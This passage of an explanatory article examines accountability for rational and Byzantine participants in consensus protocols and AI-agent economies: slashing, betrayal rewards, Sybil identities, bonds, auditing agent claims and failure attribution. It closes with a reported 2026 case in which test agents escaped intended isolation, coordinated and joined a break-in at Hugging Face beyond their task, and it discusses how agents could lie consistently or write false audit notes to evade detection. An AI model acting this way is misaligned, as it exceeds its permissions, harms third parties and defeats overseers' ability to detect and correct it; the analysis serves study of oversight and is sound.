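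An attacker could try to recover its own confiscated deposit by buying the insurance. Deb and colleagues would therefore destroy part of every confiscated deposit. If the protocol paid out 90% as insurance and destroyed 10%, an attacker that had bought all the insurance would lose only a tenth of its deposit. The destroyed part also has to be large enough to protect small users who do not buy insurance, because attackers could still profit at their expense.

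Insurance has the same weakness as slashing. The compensation comes from the confiscated deposits, so a coalition that can block the penalty can also block the compensation. And if compensation is paid in the ledger's own currency, a fall in its price leaves the victims with less than they lost.

### Rewards for betraying a coalition

A group can also pay a coalition member to expose the coalition before the fork becomes final. In *TRAP*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021) study coalitions that mix Byzantine participants with rational ones, who want to profit from a fork. They prove that under partial synchrony, a protocol with the usual fault tolerance can withstand mixed coalitions of a third or more of the participants only if enough of the rational members prefer to betray the others.

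Their protocol works as follows:

1. The participants run an accountable protocol such as Polygraph, but treat its result as provisional.
2. Each participant broadcasts an encrypted message. It normally contains the provisional result, but a traitor to the coalition puts proof of the others' guilt in it instead.
3. The participants tell each other which encrypted messages they have received, and then publish the keys.
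4. If enough messages contain the same result, it becomes final. If any contain valid proof of guilt, the group picks one traitor at random to receive a reward, confiscates the other culprits' deposits and settles the disagreement.

The encryption stops other members from copying the traitor's claim once they see that the attack has failed. The reward never exceeds what the others forfeit, so a coalition cannot profit by staging a betrayal and sharing the money.

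The protocol withstands any coalition for which

n > 3k/2 + 3t and n > 2(k + t).

With seven firms, this allows two rational cheats and one Byzantine firm. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli's example of one rational and two Byzantine participants among seven violates their own formula, since 3/2 + 6 is more than 7.

Suppose C and D are rational, E is Byzantine, and a fork would earn $90,000. E only wants to cause damage and leaves the money to the others, so C and D expect $45,000 each. If every firm has deposited $23,000, C can earn a reward of $46,000 by exposing D and E. A fork needs all three to cheat, so C can stop it by betraying the others. Without the reward, a deposit of $23,000 would not deter C even if punishment were certain, because C would lose the deposit but keep its $45,000.

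The deposits depend on a known limit to how much rational participants can gain. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli point out in their later paper on ZLB that the bound holds only while those participants gain no more than the model assumes.

Srivastava and Gujar (2024) raise a different objection in *Towards Rational Consensus in Honest Majority*. They consider a group that makes one decision after another, and a coalition whose members all stop cooperating as soon as one of them betrays it. A member that expects $45,000 from each of many future forks will not give that up for a single reward of $46,000. They prove that forking in every round is then also an equilibrium, and argue that rational members will prefer it because it pays them more. The theorem applies when the coalition has at least two more members than a fork requires, so one traitor cannot stop the attack. In a group of 100, this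 covers coalitions of 36 to 49. The argument is weaker if the group can exclude proven culprits, because a coalition that loses its members after the first fork has few future gains to protect.

Srivastava and Gujar's alternative relies on honest participants, instead of traitors, to catch double signing. Before a block becomes final, everyone shares the signed votes they have received and checks them for double signatures. Honest behaviour is then a rational participant's best choice whatever the others do, as long as Byzantine participants make up less than a quarter of the group, and Byzantine and rational participants together make up less than half. The tighter limit on Byzantine participants fits Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's trade-off between resisting forks and keeping the ledger running.

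The guarantee also requires that rational participants want only to fork the ledger. Srivastava and Gujar prove that no protocol can withstand coalitions of between a third and a half of the participants if rational participants could also profit from stopping the ledger or keeping certain transactions out. Such a coalition can stay silent whenever an honest leader proposes a block, and under partial synchrony this looks the same as a crash.

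Chung and Liu-Zhang also considered rewards for reporting double signatures. They found that their attack remains an equilibrium if coalition members can commit to losing at least as much by betraying it as they would earn in rewards.

### Profits made outside the system

All of these schemes rely on some limit to what attackers can gain. *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (2019) argues that an open system may have no such limit, because an attacker can bet against the currency on an outside market and profit from the fall in price that was supposed to deter the attack. Suppose validators have staked $30 million on a small ledger, and the attackers would lose $10 million of it by causing a fork. If they have sold $40 million of the currency short and its price falls by 30%, they gain $12 million and come out $2 million ahead.

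On a large ledger, the attackers might not find anyone willing to take the other side of such a bet. But they could have other reasons to attack, such as a stake in a rival business that would benefit from the ledger's failure. Designers cannot control how much an outsider might pay to see the system fail, even if they limit the value of the payments in each block.

*Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* (2023) reports no known attack of this kind on a major cryptocurrency, even though a few participants often hold much of the voting power. It suggests that such attacks may be hard to coordinate, or that large holders may fear a fall in the price. According to Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, attackers have succeeded against smaller currencies, double-spending $70,000 on Bitcoin Gold in 2020 and $5.6 million on Ethereum Classic. Neither currency used deposits, so these cases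 show that people fork ledgers for money when it is cheap, but not whether a deposit would have stopped them.

*Breaking Blockchain Rationality with Out-of-Band Collusion* concludes that self-interest alone cannot secure a blockchain. Some participants must stay honest even when it costs them money, or the law must punish those who don't. A court can impose penalties far larger than any deposit and confiscate profits made elsewhere, but it must first identify who holds the keys.

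## Cheap identities, fresh starts and the price of entry

Exclusion and slashing both act on keys, and anyone can generate a new key in a fraction of a second. When the seven firms expel C, it stays out because the others know which company it is and can refuse it under any name. On an open ledger, C could rejoin the same day with a fresh key and a clean record (whitewashing). It could also run twenty keys at once (Sybil identities). ZLB's guarantee that forks eventually stop assumes that neither happens during an attack.

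### One party, many identities

In 2002, Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a computer can tell whether two strangers on a network are really separate parties. If no trusted authority vouches for them, the only direct test is a task that one party couldn't do alone. The computer could require every stranger to answer within a short time, to store a large unique file, or to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

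1. A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as ρ participants. A test that an old laptop can pass lets a data centre pass thousands of times.
2. If the tests happen at different times, one party can pass any number of them by reusing the same resources.
3. If the group admits anyone whom q existing members vouch for, q false identities can vouch for an unlimited number of others.
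4. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest cheat can show a different identity to each set of q members. With 100 honest members and q = 10, it gains ten identities.

Douceur concluded that no large system could meet the conditions for reliable identity tests, such as having nearly equal machines and testing them all at the same time. Bitcoin and proof-of-stake ledgers avoid the problem by counting computing power or deposits instead of identities, so splitting either across a hundred identities adds no influence.

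In a group that counts identities, a few parties can reach the one-third threshold by running several identities each. Suppose 100 honest participants have one identity each. Attackers then need 50 identities to make up a third of the total, so if each can run ten, five attackers are enough. They are less than 5% of the 105 parties. Douceur's rule divides the tolerated share by the number of identities per attacker, which gives 3.3%. This limit is slightly stricter because it ignores how false identities enlarge the group.

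After such a fork, an accountable protocol would still produce proof of guilt against at least 50 keys, as designed, and the honest participants could expel them all. But those keys would belong to only five parties, who could return with 50 new ones and fork the ledger again. The limits that Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved on repeated forks hold only if expelled culprits stay out.

### What free name changes cost newcomers

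A group can protect itself from returning offenders by distrusting every newcomer, and Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out what this costs. In their model, players meet in random pairs, period after period, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. A player's earnings from one meeting are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
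| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player cheats | 2 | 0 |

After each period, a share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers take their places. Everyone can see the full record of every name. But a player can change its name at no cost, and then looks exactly like a newcomer.

If names are permanent, the group can sustain full cooperation with a simple rule. Players cooperate with everyone except a partner who broke the rule in the previous period, whom they cheat. Breaking the rule gains a player 1 immediately, but in the next meeting it must cooperate while its partner cheats, so it earns −1 instead of 1. Because the offender may leave before the punishment, the expected loss is 2(1 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each period. This loss is at least as large as the gain if α is no more than one half.

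If changing names is free, a player can cheat, take a new name and cheat again, earning 2 every time. The players could all threaten to cheat forever after the first offence. In theory this keeps everyone cooperating, but a single mistake, or one player who enjoys causing trouble, would end cooperation for good.

A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway to build a good record. A veteran that cheats another veteran gains 1, but if it then changes its name, it loses 2 the next time it meets a veteran. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no other arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation.

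Honest newcomers bear the loss. When a newcomer meets a veteran, they earn a total of 1 instead of 2, and the newcomer gets −1. If a tenth of the players are new in each period, 18% of meetings are between a newcomer and a veteran, and the group earns 9% less than it would under full cooperation. If only a hundredth are new, the loss is about 1%. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-Riding and Whitewashing in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, likewise found that penalising all newcomers does serious harm only when turnover is high. *The Evolution of Cooperation Under Cheap Pseudonyms* reports the same conflict in an evolutionary model, where players who judge others by reputation defeat whitewashers only if they seldom cooperate with strangers.

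Friedman and Resnick give the example of an online support group for parents of premature babies. After an impostor had deceived its members for months, they agreed to let a coordinator check that they really were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

Their remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A certificate provider gives each person exactly one identifier for a given setting, such as a set of related support groups, and encryption keeps it separate from the person's real name. If one group excludes someone, the others can too, without learning who it is, so they no longer need to mistreat newcomers. However, the provider must ensure that nobody receives two identifiers, so the scheme still needs the kind of trusted authority that Douceur described.

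### Four ways to make identity costly

| What an identity costs | Lost on exclusion | Who is kept out | How offenders evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | The price of coming back | Anyone who expects to earn less than the fee | Cheating once for a large gain and leaving |
| Bond | The deposit | Anyone without spare capital | Withdrawing before the proof appears |
| Slowly earned reputation | Future business | Newcomers who can't afford a lean start | Building or buying a spare identity |
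| Verified person or firm | Access under any name, and perhaps a lawsuit | People without documents or with a reason to stay anonymous | Using a stolen identity or a new company |

An entry fee costs an honest participant much more than a bond of the same size. Suppose a participant could gain $1,000 by cheating and would certainly be caught. A bond of slightly more than $1,000 deters the cheating, and an honest participant loses only the interest, about $50 a year at 5%. An entry fee is never returned. It also deters only offenders who want to come back, because a participant that plans to leave has already paid it. But a fee works even if nobody can prove the offence to the ledger's software, as long as the other participants refuse to deal with the old name.

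Reputation requires no capital, but how much an offender loses when it is expelled depends on how it has prepared. A participant that waits until then to start a new identity must go through the whole lean period again, but one that has been running five identities in parallel can sacrifice one and carry on with the other four. The five can also praise each other, unless the group can recognise fake customers.

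Only verification directly limits the number of identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check identities by hand or in person, which is expensive in a large system. The certifying authority also has to find and revoke lost and stolen identities.

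### Penalties that reward splitting a stake

Dividing a bond among several identities adds no votes, but it can reduce the penalty. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (Chitra, Penna and Schneider, 2025) studies this problem in restaking, where validators pledge the same deposit to several services at once. Suppose an attacker has staked 200 ether and needs only 100 to attack a service. If the penalty takes everything the offending identity holds, the attacker loses 200. If it splits its stake equally between two identities and attacks with one, it loses only 100.

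A service could instead confiscate only the part of the stake that the attack needed. Then there is no reason to hold any stake back, but there may be a reason to attack under several names. In one example, an operator with a stake of 1.5 joins an attack that needs 1.33 from it. The rule lets it keep the surplus of 0.17. If the operator attacks through three identities, the rule subtracts the surplus from each one's penalty, and the total falls to

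1.5 − (3 × 0.17) ≈ 1.

Taking the same percentage from every attacking identity removes this advantage, because the separate penalties add up to the penalty on the whole stake. But the operator can then reduce its penalty by holding some stake back. In the same example, it loses 1.40 if it attacks with its whole stake, and 1.36 if it attacks with 1.4 and keeps 0.1 under another name. Holding stake back also shrinks its share of the proceeds, so this pays only in some attacks, for example when one of several targeted services yields less than the penalty for attacking it.

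Chitra and colleagues prove that no penalty rule meeting three conditions can remove both incentives in every network. The conditions are that the rule treats identities that act alike as one, leaves the attackers with no more stake than the attack required, and never takes more than an attacker has staked. The theorem still holds if a service limits the number of identities by requiring approval for new operators, because an attacker may already have several approved identities.

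Ethereum's formula takes about the same percentage of stake from all validators that offend together, so an attacker saves nothing by dividing the attack among more of them. But the attacker can save money by keeping unneeded stake out of the attack. For example, someone who owns 40% of all stake could fork the ledger with just over a third of the total. Because Ethereum caps each validator's voting weight, any large owner already has many validators and can choose which ones to risk.

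### When a good reputation becomes a temptation

AI agents make fresh starts easier because an operator can copy a working agent and launch it under a new name, while a person who abandons a business has to build the next one. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines when the prospect of losing a good reputation is enough to keep such an agent honest.

In their model, an agent has an average rating based on some amount of evidence. A better rating brings more business, especially if it rests on a long record. In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money clients have entrusted to it. If it steals, it pays a restart cost and begins again with almost no record.

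Let v be the value of the business an agent handles per period, f the share it earns in fees and θ the share it could steal. A payment one period from now is worth β times as much as a payment today. If each job barely changes the agent's record, honest work forever is worth

f·v / (1 − β).

Stealing is worth θ·v, minus the restart cost, plus whatever the agent can earn under its new name. Both sums grow as the agent's reputation brings in more business. Stealing grows faster if

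θ > f / (1 − β),

and then a better reputation makes the agent more tempted to cheat.

In Gatta and colleagues' standard example, the fee is 6% and the agent can steal 70%. If the most reputable agent handles $10,000 per period, restarting costs the equivalent of $500, and a newly restarted agent handles $100 per period. The table applies their formula to these figures.

| β | Business per period | Value of honest work | Value of stealing once |
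|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $1,000 | $600 | $254 |
| 0.90 | $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 |
| 0.95 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $314 |
| 0.95 | $10,000 | $12,000 | $6,614 |

When β is 0.90, the restart cost keeps a little-known agent honest, but stealing is more profitable than honest work for any agent that handles more than about $4,460 per period. A client who chooses the agent with the best record therefore chooses the one with the strongest motive to steal. When β is 0.95, honest work is worth more than stealing in both cases, and the difference grows as the agent's reputation improves. β is higher when clients arrive more often, so a busy agent has more reason to protect its reputation.

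In the numerical results, cheating is generally worthwhile in fewer situations if the offender has to start again under a new name than if it keeps its old name with a lower rating. Exclusion can therefore deter an agent even when new names are free, if its old name was valuable. But the model follows only one identity at a time. An operator with several well-rated agents could abandon one and move its business to the others, so it would lose less than the model assumes.

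### When the stake costs more than the work earns

A stake can restore the incentive to be honest. Suppose β is 0.90, the agent with $10,000 of business has to stake 10% of that amount, and tying up the money costs it 3% of the stake per period. Honest work is now worth $5,700 and stealing $5,551. The stake reduces both values, but it reduces the value of stealing more.

Gatta and colleagues prove that as the required stake rises, honest agents put no more effort into quality, and may put in less, because the cost of tying up capital makes extra business less profitable. If the cost of capital is high, a larger stake can also make an agent with a lot of business more tempted to cheat. But under the model's assumptions, it never makes cheating profitable where it was unprofitable before, at least when reputation changes very slowly.

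One of those assumptions is that the stake always costs less than the fee brings in. If it cost more, honest work would lose money, and raising the stake further might lead more agents to cheat. Gatta and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it to future work.

### What ERC-8004 records

Reputation and stakes both have to attach to some identity. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard for AI agents on Ethereum so that agents from different organisations can find and assess each other. It has three registries:

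- The identity registry gives each agent a unique token and records the blockchain address that controls it. The token links to a file describing what the agent does and how to contact it.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. Each marketplace decides for itself how to turn this into a score.
- The validation registry stores other evidence, such as cryptographic proofs or hardware-backed statements about how the agent ran.

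De Rossi and colleagues want the level of security to match the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. A pizza order might need only good reviews.

The identity registry shows which address controls an agent, but not who controls the address. Gatta and colleagues call this a protocol identity, as opposed to an economic identity, which can be traced to someone who can be held responsible. One operator can register a hundred agents, have them review each other and abandon any that get into trouble.

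A good record may also outlast the agent that earned it. *ERC‑8004*, a guide by the software company BuildBear, explains that the token's owner controls the agent and can transfer ownership. A fraudster could therefore buy an agent with years of good reviews. In the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a developer objected that an agent's signature does not cover the language model it uses. An operator could replace the model and keep the reviews clients wrote about the old one.

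The proposal dates from August 2025, and CryptoSlate later reported that the specification was still a draft. A related draft from February 2026, ERC-8183, holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work, which limits what an agent can steal from that client. Gatta and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that these systems still do not necessarily connect an agent to a verified person or firm.

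### A $376,000 bond for a $100,000 task

A client that doesn't know who is behind an agent can ask for a bond instead. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) design an economy of agents with different owners and calculate how large the bond would have to be for a task worth $100,000. They assume that a cheating agent could take the full amount.

Three agents carry out the same task so that they can check each other. Ruan and Zhang assume that each honest agent has a 50% chance of detecting fraud and that each agent has a 12% chance of being willing to collude. If two or more collude, they outvote the third and escape detection. Overall, the chance of detection is 80.5%. The system then confiscates 33% of the bond, so under the deterrence condition for an offender that keeps its gain, the bond must be at least

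$100,000 / (0.805 × 0.33) ≈ $376,000.

Ruan and Zhang recommend three times this amount, about $1.13 million, to allow for errors in the estimates. The prototype's bonds are far smaller and deter only frauds worth less than about ten cents.

The size of the bond depends heavily on the design:

| Design or assumption | Minimum bond |
|---|---|
| Three agents that detect fraud independently | $376,000 |
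| Five agents instead of three | $324,000 |
| Three agents that always detect or miss the same fraud | $631,000 |
| Three independent agents, and the system confiscates the whole bond | $124,000 |

The last figure follows from the same formula and shows that about two thirds of the bond is needed only because confiscation is partial. Confiscating the whole bond would make entry cheaper, but an honest agent convicted by mistake would lose all of it.

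An honest agent gets the $376,000 back when it completes the task. For a one-day task, the lost interest is about $52 at 5% a year, or $103 at 10%. This is a small cost for an established company with idle capital, but a small operator may be unable to raise the money at all. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that well-funded incumbents could end up with the work, which would defeat the purpose of an open market.

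The cost also rises the longer the bond stays locked. At $103 a day, it would use up a 6% task fee of $6,000 in 58 days. If a system holds bonds for months so that evidence of fraud can surface, honest work could therefore stop covering the cost of the stake, a possibility that Gatta and colleagues left open.

AgentCity requires a registration stake of $10,000 per agent to discourage Sybil identities. Ruan and Zhang put the cost of running ten false agents at about $100,000. But agents can recover their stakes when they leave, so the attacker would lose only the interest on that $100,000, about $14 a day at 5%. The stake is therefore less effective against a well-funded attacker than at excluding people who don't have $10,000.

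To help small operators, Ruan and Zhang propose letting several agents contribute to a shared bond. In the published code, pool members split any penalty in proportion to their contributions. An agent that contributed 5% of a $376,000 bond would lose about $6,200 if it were caught stealing $100,000, and the other members would pay the rest. The bond would no longer deter that agent, so members would need to know whom they were pooling with.

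AgentCity also requires every agent to have a human owner who is responsible for it, and records the owner's blockchain address. But one person can create many addresses, so someone would still have to check that ten addresses don't belong to the same owner.

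## Which misconduct by AI agents can be proved

Confiscating an agent's bond or excluding the agent from a group requires a way to show that it did wrong. Double signing is easy to prove because the protocol defines the offence and the two signatures are the evidence. But an AI agent can also misreport a result, approve a payment it should have refused or quietly spoil others' work, and protocol rules don't define most of these offences.

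### The message layer and the content layer

Suppose each of the seven firms lets an AI agent decide which payments to propose and approve. Each agent has two layers. The message layer is ordinary software that numbers, signs, sends and orders messages. The content layer is the language model that determines their content. Accountable consensus covers only the message layer.

For example, the firms ask agent C whether a supplier has delivered order 12. C finds that nothing has arrived. It sends A a signed report that the goods have arrived, and sends F one that they have not. If the protocol allows only one answer per question, A and F can prove C's guilt as soon as they compare the reports, even if they don't know which one is true.

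Suppose C tells all six colleagues that the goods have arrived, and they believe it and approve the payment. The certificate is valid, the ledger does not fork, and C has signed only one answer. If the goods are later found to be missing, the signed report proves what C told the others, but not that C knew it was false. The supplier's records may have been wrong, C may have misread them, or someone may have stolen the goods after they arrived.

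An agent can therefore avoid this kind of proof by telling everyone the same lie. The protocol must also specify which messages have to match, since an agent may have good reasons to send a short summary to one agent and a detailed one to another.

A signing device like those that keep validators from voting twice could also keep an agent from equivocating, as long as the model cannot alter the device. But it could not check whether the agent's first answer was true.

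### Groups that fail to agree

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether language models can reach agreement by discussion, without a conventional protocol. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round it proposes a number, gives a reason, reads the other agents' proposals and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents finish with the same number and one of them started with it. Every message arrives on time, and no agent gains anything from a particular number.

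The researchers first ran the game 600 times without any malicious agents, using two sizes of the Qwen3 model and groups of four, eight and 16 agents. Some prompts warned that malicious agents might be present, and others did not.

| Runs without malicious agents | Successful |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Smaller model (8 billion parameters) | 15.8% |
| Larger model (14 billion parameters) | 67.4% |
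| Larger model, with the warning | 59.1% |
| Larger model, without the warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of four | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |

A few lines of ordinary code would have succeeded every time, for example by making everyone adopt the first agent's number. Both models are small and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the leading models can do. But the results are a good reason to use a conventional protocol for agreement and the model only for content.

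Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four malicious agents to a group of eight honest ones. Even one made agreement much rarer. The malicious agents hardly ever tricked the group into stopping on an invalid result. Most failures were stalls, in which the group ran out of rounds.

Stalls are the hardest faults to blame on anyone, and these were harder than most. The method in *Accountable Liveness* looks for votes that should have arrived and did not, but no votes were missing here. A malicious agent could stall the group by proposing another number, giving a plausible reason and voting to continue. The rules allowed this, and confused honest agents did the same. Each agent's private notes on its strategy might have shown whether it was malicious or confused, but the other agents could not see them, and an agent that expected an audit could write false ones.

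The software prevented malicious agents from sending different messages to different agents, so the experiment did not test equivocation, the offence that signatures prove best.

### Agents that share a model

The seven firms' protocol tolerates two faults, which is useful only if three faults are unlikely. Castro and Liskov assume that participants fail independently, but this assumption is hard to satisfy when all seven agents run the same language model, because a document that misleads one agent may also mislead the others.

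Suppose each of the seven agents has a 5% chance of accepting a certain kind of forged invoice. If their errors are independent, three or more will accept it about 0.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistake, all seven will accept it 5% of the time, 13 times as often. Real groups probably fall in between, because agents may have different information and their outputs vary at random. Using models from different developers should reduce shared errors, although they may have learned from much of the same text.

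A shared mistake also leaves no proof of guilt. If all seven agents approve the forged invoice, no two signatures conflict.

### Contradictions between signed claims

Equivocation is the simplest kind of contradiction, and a group can try to prove other kinds too. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a supply-chain system in which companies sign claims about goods, such as where a shipment is or how much of it they have used. A set of rules defines which pairs of claims cannot both be true. Anyone who finds such a pair can publish the two claims and the broken rule as proof of a contradiction, and others can check the proof without seeing the goods.

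The same idea could work for AI agents. If C signs a claim that it received 40 invoices and later signs another that it processed 45 of them, the two claims break the rule that an agent can't process more invoices than it received. An ordinary check for equivocation would miss this because C has not given two answers to the same question.

The proof identifies a culprit only when the same participant made both claims. If C claims to have sent D 40 invoices and D claims to have received 35, at least one claim is wrong, but the signatures don't show which. Cochinescu leaves such cases to people outside the system. Automatically blaming whoever spoke last would punish an honest participant who contradicted an earlier lie.

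Even when two claims by one participant seem to conflict, there may be an innocent explanation. In a supply chain, goods reported in poor condition and later in good condition may have had an authorised repair that the observer doesn't know about. If an agent reports on Monday that a program failed its tests and on Tuesday that it passed them, somebody may have fixed the program.

Observers may not have time to compare every pair of claims. If each of h observers has a probability p of finding a given contradiction, the chance that at least one finds it is

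1 − (1 − p)ʰ.

Ten observers that each check a random fifth of the pairs will find it 89% of the time if they choose their samples independently. Ten copies of a program that all check the same fifth will find it only 20% of the time, so auditors that share a model may catch less than the same number of independent auditors would.

Cochinescu tested a prototype on a single machine and recorded no false accusations, but did not test it against cheats that adapt to avoid detection. A participant that lies consistently never produces a contradiction, so the system cannot catch it. AI agents would be harder to check in practice because they usually write free text, while the rules require precise claims about quantities, times and places. An agent could avoid contradicting itself by being vague.

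### Proof of equivocation without consensus

Some groups can exclude equivocators without running a full agreement protocol. Gillespie (2026), in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, describes a system for combining numerical contributions from several organisations, such as proposed changes to a shared AI model. It works in three steps:

1. Each participant signs one contribution per round and passes on all the contributions it receives.
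2. A participant that sees two different contributions signed with the same key for the same round publishes them as proof of guilt.
3. Each participant drops everyone with a proof against them and calculates the result from the remaining contributions.

The participants don't need to vote on guilt, because those who have received the same messages hold the same contributions and proofs, and so calculate the same result, whatever order the messages arrived in. If a proof arrives late, they recalculate. This would not work for a ledger of payments, where the order determines which of two payments spending the same coin is valid.

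In a prototype with ten participants, three of them dishonest, the honest ones reached identical results even after network splits and late proofs. Those results can still be wrong, because a dishonest participant can send everyone the same harmful contribution and make it similar enough to the others to seem plausible. A statistical filter limits the damage but cannot prove that the contribution was dishonest. Exclusion is also permanent, even for a participant whose key was stolen and used by the thief to sign two contributions.

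### Replaying a model's output

In principle, an auditor could check an AI agent by replaying its log, as PeerReview does for a machine. The log would have to contain the exact prompt, the results of any searches or programs the agent ran, and the model's version and settings. The auditor would run the same model on the same input and compare the outputs.

The comparison is conclusive only if the model always gives the same output for the same input. Language models usually choose among likely next words at random, so the log would also have to include the random numbers used. Even then, the outputs may differ because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total.

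In Gillespie, participants score each contribution and keep the best ones. If two scores are almost equal, a tiny rounding difference can change which contribution a participant keeps, and the result then changes by much more than the rounding error. Allowing a small tolerance in the scores doesn't solve this, so Gillespie uses whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same answer on every machine.

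A language model chooses its answer word by word, and one different word can change everything that follows. If an auditor reruns the model and gets a different answer from the logged one, they may not be able to tell whether the operator altered the logged answer or a rounding difference changed the result. Using identical hardware and software for both runs would make replay more reliable, but the auditor would need access to that setup and to the model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

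With reproducible outputs, replay could expose an operator that edited an answer or secretly used a cheaper model. It would not expose a lie that the model itself produced, because the replay would produce the same lie. Replay can confirm that an answer came from a particular model and input, but not that the answer is true. It is more useful against an operator who instructed the model to lie, because the prompt would appear in the log.

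### Judging content by vote

When no rule can settle whether content is sound, a group can ask auditors for their opinion. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the written reasoning that AI models produce. It gives an example in which comparing only the answers would miss faulty reasoning. Two models calculate the same correct stroke-risk score for a patient. One finds high blood pressure in the patient's notes, as it should, but the other infers it from a blood test for kidney function and skips one of the scoring rules.

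Huang and colleagues' system divides the reasoning into parts and sends them to panels of auditors, made up of programs, language models and human experts. Auditors who stake more money have more heavily weighted votes, and they can earn rewards or lose part of their stake. Huang and colleagues prove, under their assumptions, that the verdicts are correct with up to 30% adversarial participation, and that honest auditors make a profit while malicious ones lose money.

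These penalties need a different justification from slashing for double signing, because no pair of signatures can show whether an auditor's opinion was honest. If a system treats disagreement with the majority as evidence of dishonesty, it will punish an auditor that catches a mistake the others missed. Auditors that expect to be outvoted would then have a reason to keep quiet. The danger is greatest when most of the panel runs the same model, because a shared mistake can produce a large majority.

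In experiments, the system was 72.4% accurate, 4 to 18% better than the alternatives. That may be useful for finding weak reasoning, but a dissenter could still be right in many cases.

### Finding the responsible agent in ordinary logs

Most groups of AI agents have no formal claims or auditors, only a log of their messages and actions. When a task fails, the developers want to know which agent caused it to fail. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. They usually give the log to a language model and ask it to name the agent responsible and the step where it made the mistake.

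Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, is a common test for these methods. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it contains 184 logs of failed tasks in which human experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive error. Automatically designed teams of agents produced 126 of the logs, and Magentic-One, a hand-designed team, produced the other 58.

Huang and colleagues report that their attribution method finds the root cause 70% of the time, compared with 54 to 63% for standard methods. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared on Who&When was much less accurate at identifying the exact step at fault than the agent at fault. These methods can help a developer decide where to look first. But if a system confiscated a bond every time a method with 70% accuracy identified a culprit, about three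 in ten penalties would be mistakes.

An error may spread through several agents before anyone notices it. If C gives D a wrong figure and D uses it in the final answer, D may seem responsible. Huang and colleagues note that automated judges tend to blame the last agent that handled the answer. Knowing what D saw would help, but the Who&When logs contain only what each agent produced. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a newer benchmark, TraceElephant. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that this benchmark also records the information each agent had at every step.

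High scores can also be misleading. Who&When Pro, a larger successor, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators inserted an error into successful runs and kept only those that then failed, so they know which agent and step caused the failure (*ReCast*, 2026). But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the benchmark, the agent's written reasoning always stopped after the inserted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning finds the error there 99.7% of the time, without analysing what went wrong. Real failures are unlikely to have such a marker.

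Human experts don't always agree either. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people examined each of 486 failed runs and marked the critical error. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 for customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120 steps. In about 8% of the programming runs, no two annotators gave a matching label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several reasonable explanations, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. If C supplies a wrong figure and D fails to check it, both contributed, and nobody can tell from the log how much checking D owed the other agents.

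### The Hugging Face investigation

The logs in Who&When and Who&When Pro contain mistakes but no attempts to hide misconduct. A much larger case from July 2026 involved both mistakes and attempts to hide misconduct. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks and had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

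Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the evidence on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched them for the action that sent each message. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more.

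With this evidence, they could reconstruct the roles of individual agents in some detail. One agent set up the message board. Another took over its notes and became a coordinator, sending about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the coordinator. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. Most of these took part anyway, but at least one decided not to.

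This would not count as proof of guilt in an accountable protocol, because the agents had not broken a voting rule and anyone on the board could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages between them, less than 1% of the board's traffic. A signature showed that a message came from the same key as earlier ones, but it did not show which agent held the key, because the agents had created the keys themselves. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

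The investigators instead used the transcripts to link names to agents. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and attested that it had not redacted them. Readers have to trust both OpenAI and the investigators, whereas anyone can check a pair of conflicting signatures.

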